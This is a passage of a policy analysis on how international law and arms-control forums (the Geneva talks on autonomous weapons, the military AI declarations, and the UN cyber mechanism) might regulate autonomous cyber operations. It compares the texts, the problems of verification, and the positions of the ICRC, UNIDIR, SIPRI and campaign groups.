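States do attribute cyberattacks publicly, but slowly. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. A joint investigation by several countries would be more persuasive than an accusation by the victim's allies, though each country would have to share evidence that might reveal its intelligence methods. The accused state or an ally might also block the investigation. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate concluded that Syria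 had used the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that autumn.

A state whose agent accidentally entered the wrong network could use the US–China channel to identify the agent, explain how to stop it and hand over its logs. The state would have much less reason to cooperate if the intrusion had been deliberate. Wu reports that the US and Chinese governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

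### Drones have the same problem

A physical weapon's autonomy also comes from software. Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself, because its owner could install a modified program soon after the inspection. Kallenborn (2025) makes the same point in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, noting that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. Verifying how much a drone decides for itself is therefore hardly easier than verifying the same for a hacking agent.

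Possession and use are easier to verify for drones than for cyber capabilities. A state needs factories to build thousands of drones, whereas it can copy software quickly. Investigators can also examine the hardware of drones that crash. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving remote commands probably operated autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. He also suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage, or for more drones than human operators could control. These clues are imperfect, because a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and a large group of drones may be following preprogrammed routes.

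Altmann observed in 2024 that verification had not yet been prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, but states have been drafting rules for these weapons. A government that supports those rules cannot consistently reject a requirement for human approval of cyber operations merely because nobody can inspect for compliance. It would have a stronger case against a ban on possessing certain software, because drones and code differ most in how easily possession can be verified.

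### Treaties without inspectors

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* argues that governments are unlikely to reach such agreements if they cannot detect cheating, and some people consider an unverifiable limit worthless. States have nevertheless accepted several arms treaties without inspectors, with mixed results.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. Inspectors might have exposed it much earlier.

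CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) nevertheless credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The size of that part is hard to judge because germs are difficult to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops, so many armies had little use for them anyway. But the treaty gave governments a reason to close programmes and made it shameful to start new ones.

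Adding verification to a treaty later has proved very difficult. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the BWC stopped in 2001. A working group is now trying again, and by 18 August 2026 its members had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of a draft report. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. The session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events. The group's last meeting is due to start on 7 December.

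Most rules in the CCW have no verification system either. There is no well-documented case of an army using lasers designed to blind since the protocol against them took effect in 1998, although armies had little need for such lasers. Compliance with the protocol on incendiary weapons has been worse. In 2016 Human Rights Watch accused the joint Syrian and Russian military operation of using them in civilian areas of Aleppo and Idlib. Russia is a party to that protocol, which forbids dropping incendiary weapons on military targets among concentrations of civilians. Photographs, videos and witnesses provided the evidence without any need for treaty inspectors.

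Inspections do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and accepted inspectors, but still used sarin in 2017. The claim that unverifiable limits are worthless is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that a state should not rely on such a limit when a rival could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

That version has different consequences for different cyber rules. A state that secretly skips human approval gains some speed, but a rival that keeps the rule loses only minutes in most offensive operations. The rival can accept the rule without proof that others comply, and doing so also reduces the risk of its own agents causing a disaster. A violator of a ban on self-spreading tools could hide its worm in storage, but once released, the worm would leave copies on its victims' computers.

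*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity. A state that breaks an agreement can expect others to do the same, but only if they detect the violation. A ban on sending autonomous agents into nuclear command systems would be hard to enforce this way because the intruder tries to stay unnoticed, the victim may conceal the discovery, and neither can easily prove whether a person approved the entry. A secret violation might also let the attacker disable its rival's nuclear forces. The ban would therefore need verification more than the other designs, and it would also be the hardest to verify.

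## Whether military AI declarations and resolutions cover cyber

States willing to accept a limit without inspectors still need a text that includes it. Since 2023, states have agreed on several texts about military AI that apply to many uses besides weapons. These could cover an autonomous cyber operation even if software never counts as a weapon.

### The American declaration of 2023

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries, not including China, had joined by mid-November. The number had reached 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Israel told the UN in April 2025 that it had recently endorsed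 the declaration.

The word "cyber" does not appear in the declaration, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include a hacking agent. The definition covers machines doing tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, including tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm". In a commentary on the declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" include weapons as well as software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence or runs a payroll. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration.

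Whether a worm with fixed rules counts as AI is harder to decide. Stuxnet found one plant's centrifuges among thousands of computers, which would take a person some intelligence, but many engineers would hesitate to call its checklist AI. NotPetya followed even simpler rules and is less likely to count.

Suppose the cyber unit in the radar example belonged to a state that had endorsed the declaration. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", which surely include an agent that can black out a hospital. The unit should define the agent's uses explicitly, test it for those uses, and train the people who operate or approve it. It should also be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating the agent. Steene and Jenks add that this last measure applies even to capabilities not used in an attack, so it would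 cover an agent sent only to steal files.

The declaration's ten measures would give the commander the training to judge whether to use the agent, and a way to stop it, but none would require her to approve which circuit breaker it switches off.

In the declaration, the United States told other governments that senior officials will oversee its most consequential military AI, and the declaration does not exclude cyber capabilities. Steene and Jenks give the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of such oversight. These reviews are the best-known American process of this kind, but the directive excludes cyber capabilities. A classified process may cover them.

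The declaration also addresses "military organizations", so a state whose civilian intelligence service does most of its hacking could carry out every measure without changing those operations.

### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Hague meeting was also the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a "Call to Action" there. This count comes from the Dutch contribution to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General that reproduces states' views.

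More than 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. In its contribution to the UN report, Italy describes the blueprint as a set of principles that include compliance with international law, human accountability, reliable systems and "appropriate human involvement". The blueprint also calls on states to develop effective legal reviews.

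Support fell at the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration at first, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report by Waldersee (2026) published in Dawn. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 supporters, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

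*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the A Coruña document, does not define military AI. Its only mention of cyber lists "cyber threats", along with the manipulation of data and models, as risks to AI systems. In 2019, states in the Geneva talks also treated hacking as a danger to military technology rather than a use of it.

Some of the document's recommendations would still suit a cyber unit. It recommends that states review the legality of AI-enabled means and methods of warfare, as well as weapons. It also recommends audit trails, incident reporting and clear chains of command, and suggests that states consider digital forensics. These measures could help a government establish who approved an operation and what the agent did afterwards.

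### The Secretary-General's report and the two resolutions

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The United States voted for it, while China abstained in the First Committee, as SIPRI noted. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the subject, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That focus left those weapons to the talks in Geneva and allowed for views on cyber operations.

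The Secretary-General's report, published in June 2025, could have addressed cyber at length but covers it only briefly. The summary of states' views includes the use of AI in cyber defence, the vulnerability of AI systems to cyberattacks, and the possible misuse of AI for such attacks, including against critical infrastructure. The Secretary-General's own conclusions cover the use of force, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the military use of civilian AI, but do not mention cyber operations.

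Several governments were more specific. Indonesia wanted the UN to discuss capabilities that do not work by physical force, and gave "autonomous cyberwarfare systems" as its first example. Mexico warned of "automated offensive use without adequate oversight" in cyber operations. The Netherlands feared that automated cyberattacks could damage trust between states already close to conflict.

Norway was concerned that software that responds to attacks without adequate human involvement could cause rapid escalation, and it wanted states to address AI in cyber operations. In Geneva sixteen months later, Norway's delegate assumed that most weapons have a kinetic effect and did not raise software. The contrast suggests that whether governments mention cyber depends a lot on the question a forum asks.

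Pakistan came closest to proposing a rule. It wanted the Conference on Disarmament, a UN negotiating forum that works by consensus, to consider prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate data or to target nuclear command, control and communications systems. Such a prohibition would be broader than a ban on sending autonomous agents into those systems, because it would also cover AI tools that a person directs at every step. It would not cover break-ins by a simple worm or by a human hacker working without AI.

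On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and five against, from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The United States and Israel had supported the first resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the new text as authorising a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to summarise the exchanges for the First Committee's session that autumn.

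In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States objected to the UN's role. It said it would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI", but it welcomed engagement with other countries outside the UN. Two months later it declined to endorse the A Coruña document, a non-binding text from outside the UN, so it evidently objects to more than the UN's role.

### Human judgement in the AI texts and in Geneva

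The Geneva text requires "control and human judgment" over a weapon's use, and its December 2025 draft linked this to limits on targets, duration and area. The texts on military AI are less demanding. The American declaration calls for training people to make "context-informed judgments" about a system. Under the A Coruña text, AI tools that advise on decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the right degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances, including the system's benefits and risks.

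The table applies all three to the agent that cuts the radar's power.

| Question | Geneva text | Political Declaration | A Coruña document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply if the agent is not a weapon? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover building the agent before a war? | Probably not: the final report no longer refers to development | Yes | Yes |
| Must a person assess the effects of this attack? | Yes, in the December 2025 draft | Not expressly | Not expressly |
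| Does it cover a tool that only proposes targets? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the United States, China and Russia accept it? | All three joined the consensus | The United States endorsed it; China did not join at its launch | None of the three is listed |

Governments also disagree about what control means for AI in general. In its submission, Norway calls for "meaningful human control", including the means to correct a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Netherlands argues that more human control does not necessarily make AI more responsible, and would decide the degree of control case by case. Deciding case by case is reasonable for a payroll program or a translation tool, but for an agent that can shut down a substation, it would be safer to agree on a minimum in advance, because a commander under pressure has an incentive to decide that little control is needed.

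Russia would allow either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" to intervene in an AI-based weapon. Read literally, this would let a second program supervise a hacking agent, much as Pakistan feared in Geneva. Russia says that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, but a state could accept responsibility for an attack that nobody had assessed beforehand.

### The case for a broader text

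The main advantage of regulating cyber operations through texts on military AI is that states can avoid arguing over what counts as a "weapon". If an AI agent opens a circuit breaker with a routine command, a lawyer applying the Geneva text has to identify a weapon in the operation, while one applying the American declaration only has to establish that the armed forces used AI. The declaration also applies whether or not the agent has engaged a target, so the same measures cover both intrusion and effects.

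The Geneva description of an autonomous weapon leaves out tools that propose targets to a person. SIPRI warns that adding such decision-support tools to the Geneva talks could reopen the description and take the group "back to square one". A separate, broader text on military AI can also cover these tools without that risk.

Both the declaration and the A Coruña document apply from the start of development, which matters for cyber operations because states do much of the preparation in peacetime. A ministry that follows these texts would ask at the design stage how to stop an agent. Once the agent is inside a power company's network, it may be too late to add a reliable off switch.

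The General Assembly also has the advantage of being able to adopt resolutions by majority vote. Russia or the United States could have blocked a text in Geneva alone, but even together they could not block resolution 80/58.

### The case against

None of these texts creates new legal obligations, which is a real weakness, but the alternatives are currently not much stronger. The Geneva talks have produced no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the UN's norms for cyberspace are voluntary. A voluntary text can still give officials a standard to build into their own orders and contracts. If the Geneva group produces a binding protocol, the gap in legal force between it and these texts will be larger.

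Weak support from the major powers is a more serious problem. China did not join the American declaration or two of the three summit documents, and the United States has stopped supporting the UN resolutions. Russia considers the REAIM summits divisive and wants to keep discussions of military AI in Geneva and in the UN Disarmament Commission. A text negotiated outside the UN to satisfy the United States will therefore probably not satisfy Russia. These three states have some of the most capable cyber forces, so rules they ignore would leave out many of the most important operations.

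Even willing governments may not apply a general text on military AI to cyber. Military AI includes target recognition, nuclear warning, logistics and recruitment, and a ministry can show progress on any of these without changing how its hackers work. Some states also want future rules to distinguish clearly between lethal and non-lethal uses. Argentina suggested this in its submission and gave cyberdefence as an example of a useful non-lethal application. If states follow that approach, they will probably classify most cyber operations as non-lethal and restrict them less, including an attack on a power grid that endangers patients only indirectly.

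A text on AI may also fail to cover fixed-rule worms, which can be the hardest programs to stop. The states in these talks are trying to govern a technology, but for cyber operations it is more useful to distinguish by whether a person can foresee and stop the effects.

### AI in the permanent cyber mechanism

The UN's permanent cyber body, the Global Mechanism, does not have this problem because it deals with what states do to each other's computers, however they do it. It inherited AI as one of many threats, so a government that wants rules on human approval would have to propose them.

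The Global Mechanism also has broader political support than any of the texts on military AI. The United States joined the consensus on the cyber process and recognised the "significance of the Global Mechanism" in the same statement in which it rejected the second AI resolution. Russia has long wanted binding agreements on information security. Both governments are willing to discuss cyber operations there, although neither position amounts to support for limits on autonomous software. The mechanism's work also extends to peacetime and to intelligence services, which the American declaration on military AI does not clearly cover.

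Its main disadvantages are that it works by consensus, that its members still disagree about IHL, and that it has no wording on human judgement. Delegates could borrow wording from the texts on military AI, such as the American declaration's measures on senior oversight and on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. If delegates applied those measures to any software that could damage critical infrastructure, the measures would cover worms as well as language-model agents. Delegates would have to add a requirement that a person approve the effects, since the declaration has none.

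When the two subjects are kept in separate forums, delegates in each can leave AI-enabled hacking to the other. Egypt wanted the UN's work on military AI to complement the cyber talks because AI and cyber operations overlap. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* describes how discussions of AI and security spread to more forums during 2025. That spread makes such coordination harder for small foreign ministries. A practical division would be for states to write any rule on autonomous operations in the cyber mechanism, and to use the military AI talks to compare how armed forces train people, test software and keep records. The officials who run cyber units would need to attend both.

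## Positions of the ICRC, UNIDIR, SIPRI and campaign groups

The organisations that advise and lobby governments on autonomous weapons mostly keep cyber operations separate too. None of the main ones appears to have asked states to add software to a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2017, UNIDIR advised against merging the two subjects, and the ICRC has asked states in the UN cyber talks whether autonomous cyber capabilities need new limits. The others have said little or nothing on the question, which could mean that they oppose the idea or have other priorities.

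### The ICRC's question to the cyber talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. It came closest to applying the same thinking to software in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (June 2019), which gives the examples of a program that searches for vulnerabilities by itself and one that defends a network while automatically launching counter-attacks. The ICRC wrote that people might describe some of these systems as "digital autonomous weapons", and that they could raise similar questions about human control.

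This was an observation rather than a proposal. The same paper lists questions states should settle about physical weapons, such as how much supervision and predictability to require, but does not extend the list to software. The ICRC said its focus in cyber warfare remained upholding existing law and protecting civilian infrastructure.

The ICRC's later position paper on autonomous weapons does not settle whether autonomous cyber capabilities count as such weapons. The paper lists five subjects that it leaves aside, including accountability, law enforcement and proliferation, but cyber operations appear neither in that list nor in its definition of autonomous weapons. An edition of the ICRC's regular report on challenges in armed conflict covers cyber technology and autonomous weapons under separate headings, while treating both as subject to IHL.

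In July 2026, the ICRC returned to autonomy in cyber operations in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a paper for the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent cyber body. The paper uses the UN's term for cyber, "information and communication technologies" (ICTs), and describes six threats, the last of which is AI. According to the ICRC, some AI tools can now handle complex tasks at every stage of an operation, from reconnaissance to causing effects, and both state operators and civilian hackers are using AI. It fears that more speed and autonomy will lead to indiscriminate attacks, damage to critical infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation. It asks states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection from "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities", or "whether additional limits are needed". Noa Schreuer, an ICRC legal adviser,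 put the same question to delegates in New York on 22 July, according to the ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026).

A month later the ICRC sent the Geneva talks a working paper urging states not to narrow the description of an autonomous weapon. The paper did not mention cyber, and all its examples of targets were physical. The ICRC's stated position is therefore that it is an open question whether autonomous cyber capabilities need new limits. It has not said which forum should write such limits, but it has raised the matter only with the body in New York.

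The ICRC is more cautious about new cyber rules than about new weapons rules. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it asks for prohibitions that go beyond existing IHL. In the earlier cyber working group, it told delegates that negotiating shared understandings or a binding instrument must not "cast doubt" on the protection civilians already have. The ICRC is probably more careful there because the cyber talks are less settled. States that resist the automatic application of IHL in those talks could treat a request for new limits as an admission that existing law does not cover the problem.

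### UNIDIR's advice against a merger

UNIDIR published the fullest statement by any of these bodies, a 2017 paper by Vignard. The institute took responsibility for the paper's views, so they were its position at the time as well as hers.

Vignard concluded that cyber operations might belong in the Geneva talks, depending on how states defined an autonomous weapon. She did not accept the argument that cyberattacks fall outside the talks because they are not "lethal". Stuxnet had shown that code can have physical effects, which could kill people directly.

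She also warned that excluding cyber would not fully separate the subjects, because what states said about human control of weapons could have "normative or even legal ramifications" for autonomous cyber operations. If states agree that the law of armed conflict requires a person to judge each attack, a government would struggle to explain why an attack that uses code needs no such judgment. Türkiye's statement in September 2026 that the agreed wording creates no new legal standard supports this argument. If the wording only restates existing law, that law already covers cyber attacks, whereas a new rule written for autonomous weapons would apply only to those weapons.

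Even so, Vignard wrote that the two discussions "should not be merged", because basic concepts of the UN Charter, such as "territory" and "armed attack", are hard to apply to intangible operations but not to physical weapons. This is a good reason not to combine the whole agendas, since the cyber talks deal largely with peacetime, but a weaker reason to keep a program like NotPetya out of a rule on weapons used in war. Once a war has begun, lawyers seldom need to ask whether another operation is serious enough to count as an "armed attack" that justifies self-defence.

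Vignard wanted governments to bring more computer scientists into the weapons talks and pay less attention to the physical object, because code is what makes a drone autonomous. UNIDIR's later work for the Geneva delegates did not extend this focus on code to cyber, since its 2026 scenarios covered air, land and sea. The 2017 advice predates language-model agents, but it rests mainly on legal differences between the two fields, which have changed much less than the technology.

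### SIPRI and the wider debate on military AI

SIPRI researchers have studied how far states should widen the autonomous weapons debate, but they are mainly concerned with other military uses of AI. In a 2025 essay, they wrote that adding subjects such as human rights or the risk of escalation would force states to either spend more time or discuss everything more superficially. Small delegations may not have the staff for a wider agenda. The researchers also noted that many states like the limited scope of the Geneva talks, and that the talks are one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control. The essay does not mention cyber operations.

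Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, were more favourable to linking the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. They interviewed non-governmental organisations and officials from every UN regional group, and found that governments mostly tried to stop the two sets of talks from duplicating or contradicting each other. Few looked for ways one could help the other. They thought states might be missing an opportunity, because autonomous weapons and military AI both change the human role in decisions to use force. They recommended that policy on autonomous weapons take account of these common risks.

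An agent that shuts down a power station could raise the same concern, but Blanchard and Goussac did not apply their argument to hacking. Their main example was software that helps commanders choose targets, and they mentioned cyber operations only in connection with legal manuals. Counting them as supporters of including cyber would overstate their position. Their recommendation is also not an official SIPRI position, since the institute's governing board takes no responsibility for the views in its publications.

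Some of their interviewees also objected to widening the debate. They feared that folding autonomous weapons into a general process on military AI would amount to admitting that the Geneva talks were failing. They thought hopes for a binding treaty depended on keeping autonomous weapons as a separate subject in a separate forum. The same fear would apply to a merger with cyber, which would bring in even more disputed law.

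### Campaign groups

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for the last months of the Geneva mandate, does not mention cyber operations. Besides a ban on weapons that target people, the campaign wanted negotiators to address "other issues currently not under discussion" in the Geneva group. A government could try to use that phrase to raise the issue of software, but the campaign did not suggest doing so.

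The campaign cared less about the forum than about starting negotiations. It pointed out that Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. Any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, a negotiating conference must follow. States outside the convention could also attend. Article 8 does not settle how the conference would adopt a text.

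Human Rights Watch has described the problem as one of robots from the beginning. According to Blanchard and Goussac, its 2012 report with Harvard's human rights clinic called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", meaning robots that select targets and deliver force without human input. A computer worm is not a robot in the ordinary sense, but the two organisations were describing what alarmed them, and their definition does not show that they had considered covering software and decided against it.

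Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will have no well-known position on including cyber either, although both have published on autonomous weapons for years and may have commented on it somewhere. Reaching Critical Will follows the UN talks on both autonomous weapons and cyber, but has reported on them in separate publications. Article 36's argument that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack would apply to many cyber attacks, whether or not the group meant it to.

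ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, has long worked on cyber security and has followed autonomous weapons since 2014, but its October 2025 article *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* does not mention cyber in its list of difficult questions facing delegates. The list covers definitions, the choice between a ban and restrictions, the place of human rights law, who may take part, and how fast to move. The omission is weak evidence of the foundation's views, because the article is short, the foundation's president, Daniel Stauffacher, wrote it with the help of ChatGPT, and it gives the wrong year for the end of the group's mandate.

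Campaigners who want limits on autonomous hacking can now also seek them outside the autonomous weapons debate, through the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security. Civil society was largely absent from the security side of cyber policy in 2017, but the digital rights group Access Now addressed the Mechanism's first substantive session in July 2026. Its *Oral Statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) drew on consultations with other non-governmental participants, who expected to contribute to the Mechanism's thematic groups in December.

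### Scholars who study both fields

Vignard cites a two-part paper by Caitríona Heinl, published in 2015 by the Singapore school RSIS, as some of the first analysis of the overlap between cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Heinl examined the military and cyber implications of autonomy together, which does not amount to proposing one treaty for both. In the same year, Kenneth Anderson compared the legal and strategic features of cyberwar, drones and autonomous weapons.

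In their 2021 edited volume, Liivoja and Väljataga wanted to merge the discussions of how international law applies to cyber operations and to autonomous systems. They found the separation odd because programmers write most cyber tools in advance to work without further instructions, which makes some autonomy almost unavoidable. They thought the Geneva delegates had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon.

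But they wanted lawyers to share their analysis, which does not require a joint diplomatic negotiation. They doubted that a "complete regulatory paradigm shift" was necessary or desirable. Legal duties fall on people and states, so they focused on whether a commander can obey the law while using the software. They thought autonomy made this harder to assess but seldom left a gap in the law. One exception was criminal responsibility, because war crimes usually require knowledge or intent, and someone who releases unpredictable software may have been only reckless.

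Liivoja and Väljataga expected defensive software to raise more legal problems than offensive tools. Attackers generally built a tool for one operation, so lawyers could study its target and likely effects beforehand. A defensive program that pursues intruders into other networks has to identify the source of a threat and choose a response by itself, possibly before anyone has established whether the law of armed conflict applies. The distinction was reasonable in 2021 but is less convincing now that an armed force can give the same general-purpose agent a new target every day, because its lawyers may get no more warning of an attack than of a defensive response.

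### The case for including software

Supporters of a wider treaty could argue that rules which omit software will become outdated. The protocol on blinding lasers is already 31 years old, and if a protocol on autonomous weapons lasts as long, armed forces will probably be using hacking agents routinely for much of that time. None of the organisations in this section has made this argument about cyber. Some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees had a related worry, that states which settle the rules too soon may miss the most common uses of autonomous weapons, but they saw this as a reason to wait rather than to widen the rules.

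States can amend a treaty, as they did with the CCW's rules on mines in 1996. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and a government that already relies on hacking agents will be less willing to limit them. Including software early would therefore be easier. Rules on software could also go out of date, especially lists of prohibited tools, which Vignard expected to be obsolete before states could agree on them. A requirement that a person approve an attack's effects would be less likely to go out of date because it does not depend on any particular tool.

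Another argument is that the same AI may control both kinds of system. Vignard quotes the security researcher Alessandro Guarino, who wrote in 2013 that software agents and robots differ mainly in the environment where they operate. Shared technology does not by itself justify a shared treaty, since tanks and tractors both have diesel engines. The argument is stronger when the two systems are alternatives. If an AI planning system can disable a radar with either a drone or a network attack, and only the drone must be under human control, a commander in a hurry has a reason to choose the network attack. Sometimes the network attack is more humane, but less scrutiny should not be a reason to choose it.

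### The case for leaving it out

The main argument for keeping cyber out is that the Geneva group works by consensus, so adding cyber could prevent an agreement on machines that kill people. SIPRI's researchers made the same argument about decision-support tools. Applying it to cyber is an inference, but a sound one, because states disagree on whether code can be a weapon.

Delegates who spent 2027 arguing about software would also have less time for the ban that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want on weapons that target people. That ban is more urgent than the software question, because Stop Killer Robots reports that autonomous weapons are already reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, while no language-model agent is publicly known to have caused damage in a war.

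This argument depends on the talks having a real chance of success, which is doubtful after Russia blocked even the word "negotiate" in November 2026. If the talks fail anyway, leaving cyber out will have achieved nothing. A treaty among willing states, like the landmine ban, would avoid the veto and could include software. But many of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought rules need the support of the states most likely to use the weapons. Some disagreed, because they did not want a few military powers to decide how the law develops. The absence of those powers would be especially damaging for rules on cyber operations, because other states could not easily detect whether they were following the rules without having joined.

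Governments that want to keep cyber out could say nothing or write an explicit exclusion, as the Pentagon did. An exclusion would reassure states that fear for their cyber operations, but a defence ministry could later cite it as evidence that states had decided not to require human judgement over cyber attacks. The ICRC warned about this kind of doubt. If delegates insist on an exclusion, they could add that it does not affect the law that already applies to cyber operations.

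States could also study the question without putting it into a treaty. Several of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought a standing group of experts on autonomous weapons was feasible, because states agree more easily on a procedure than on a rule. Such a group could examine hacking agents without first deciding that they are weapons. There is also at least a small precedent for discussing the subject in the cyber talks. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, the chair's summary of a UN consultation in December 2019 noted that autonomous features could make cyber technologies less predictable and become a source of "anxiety and mistrust".
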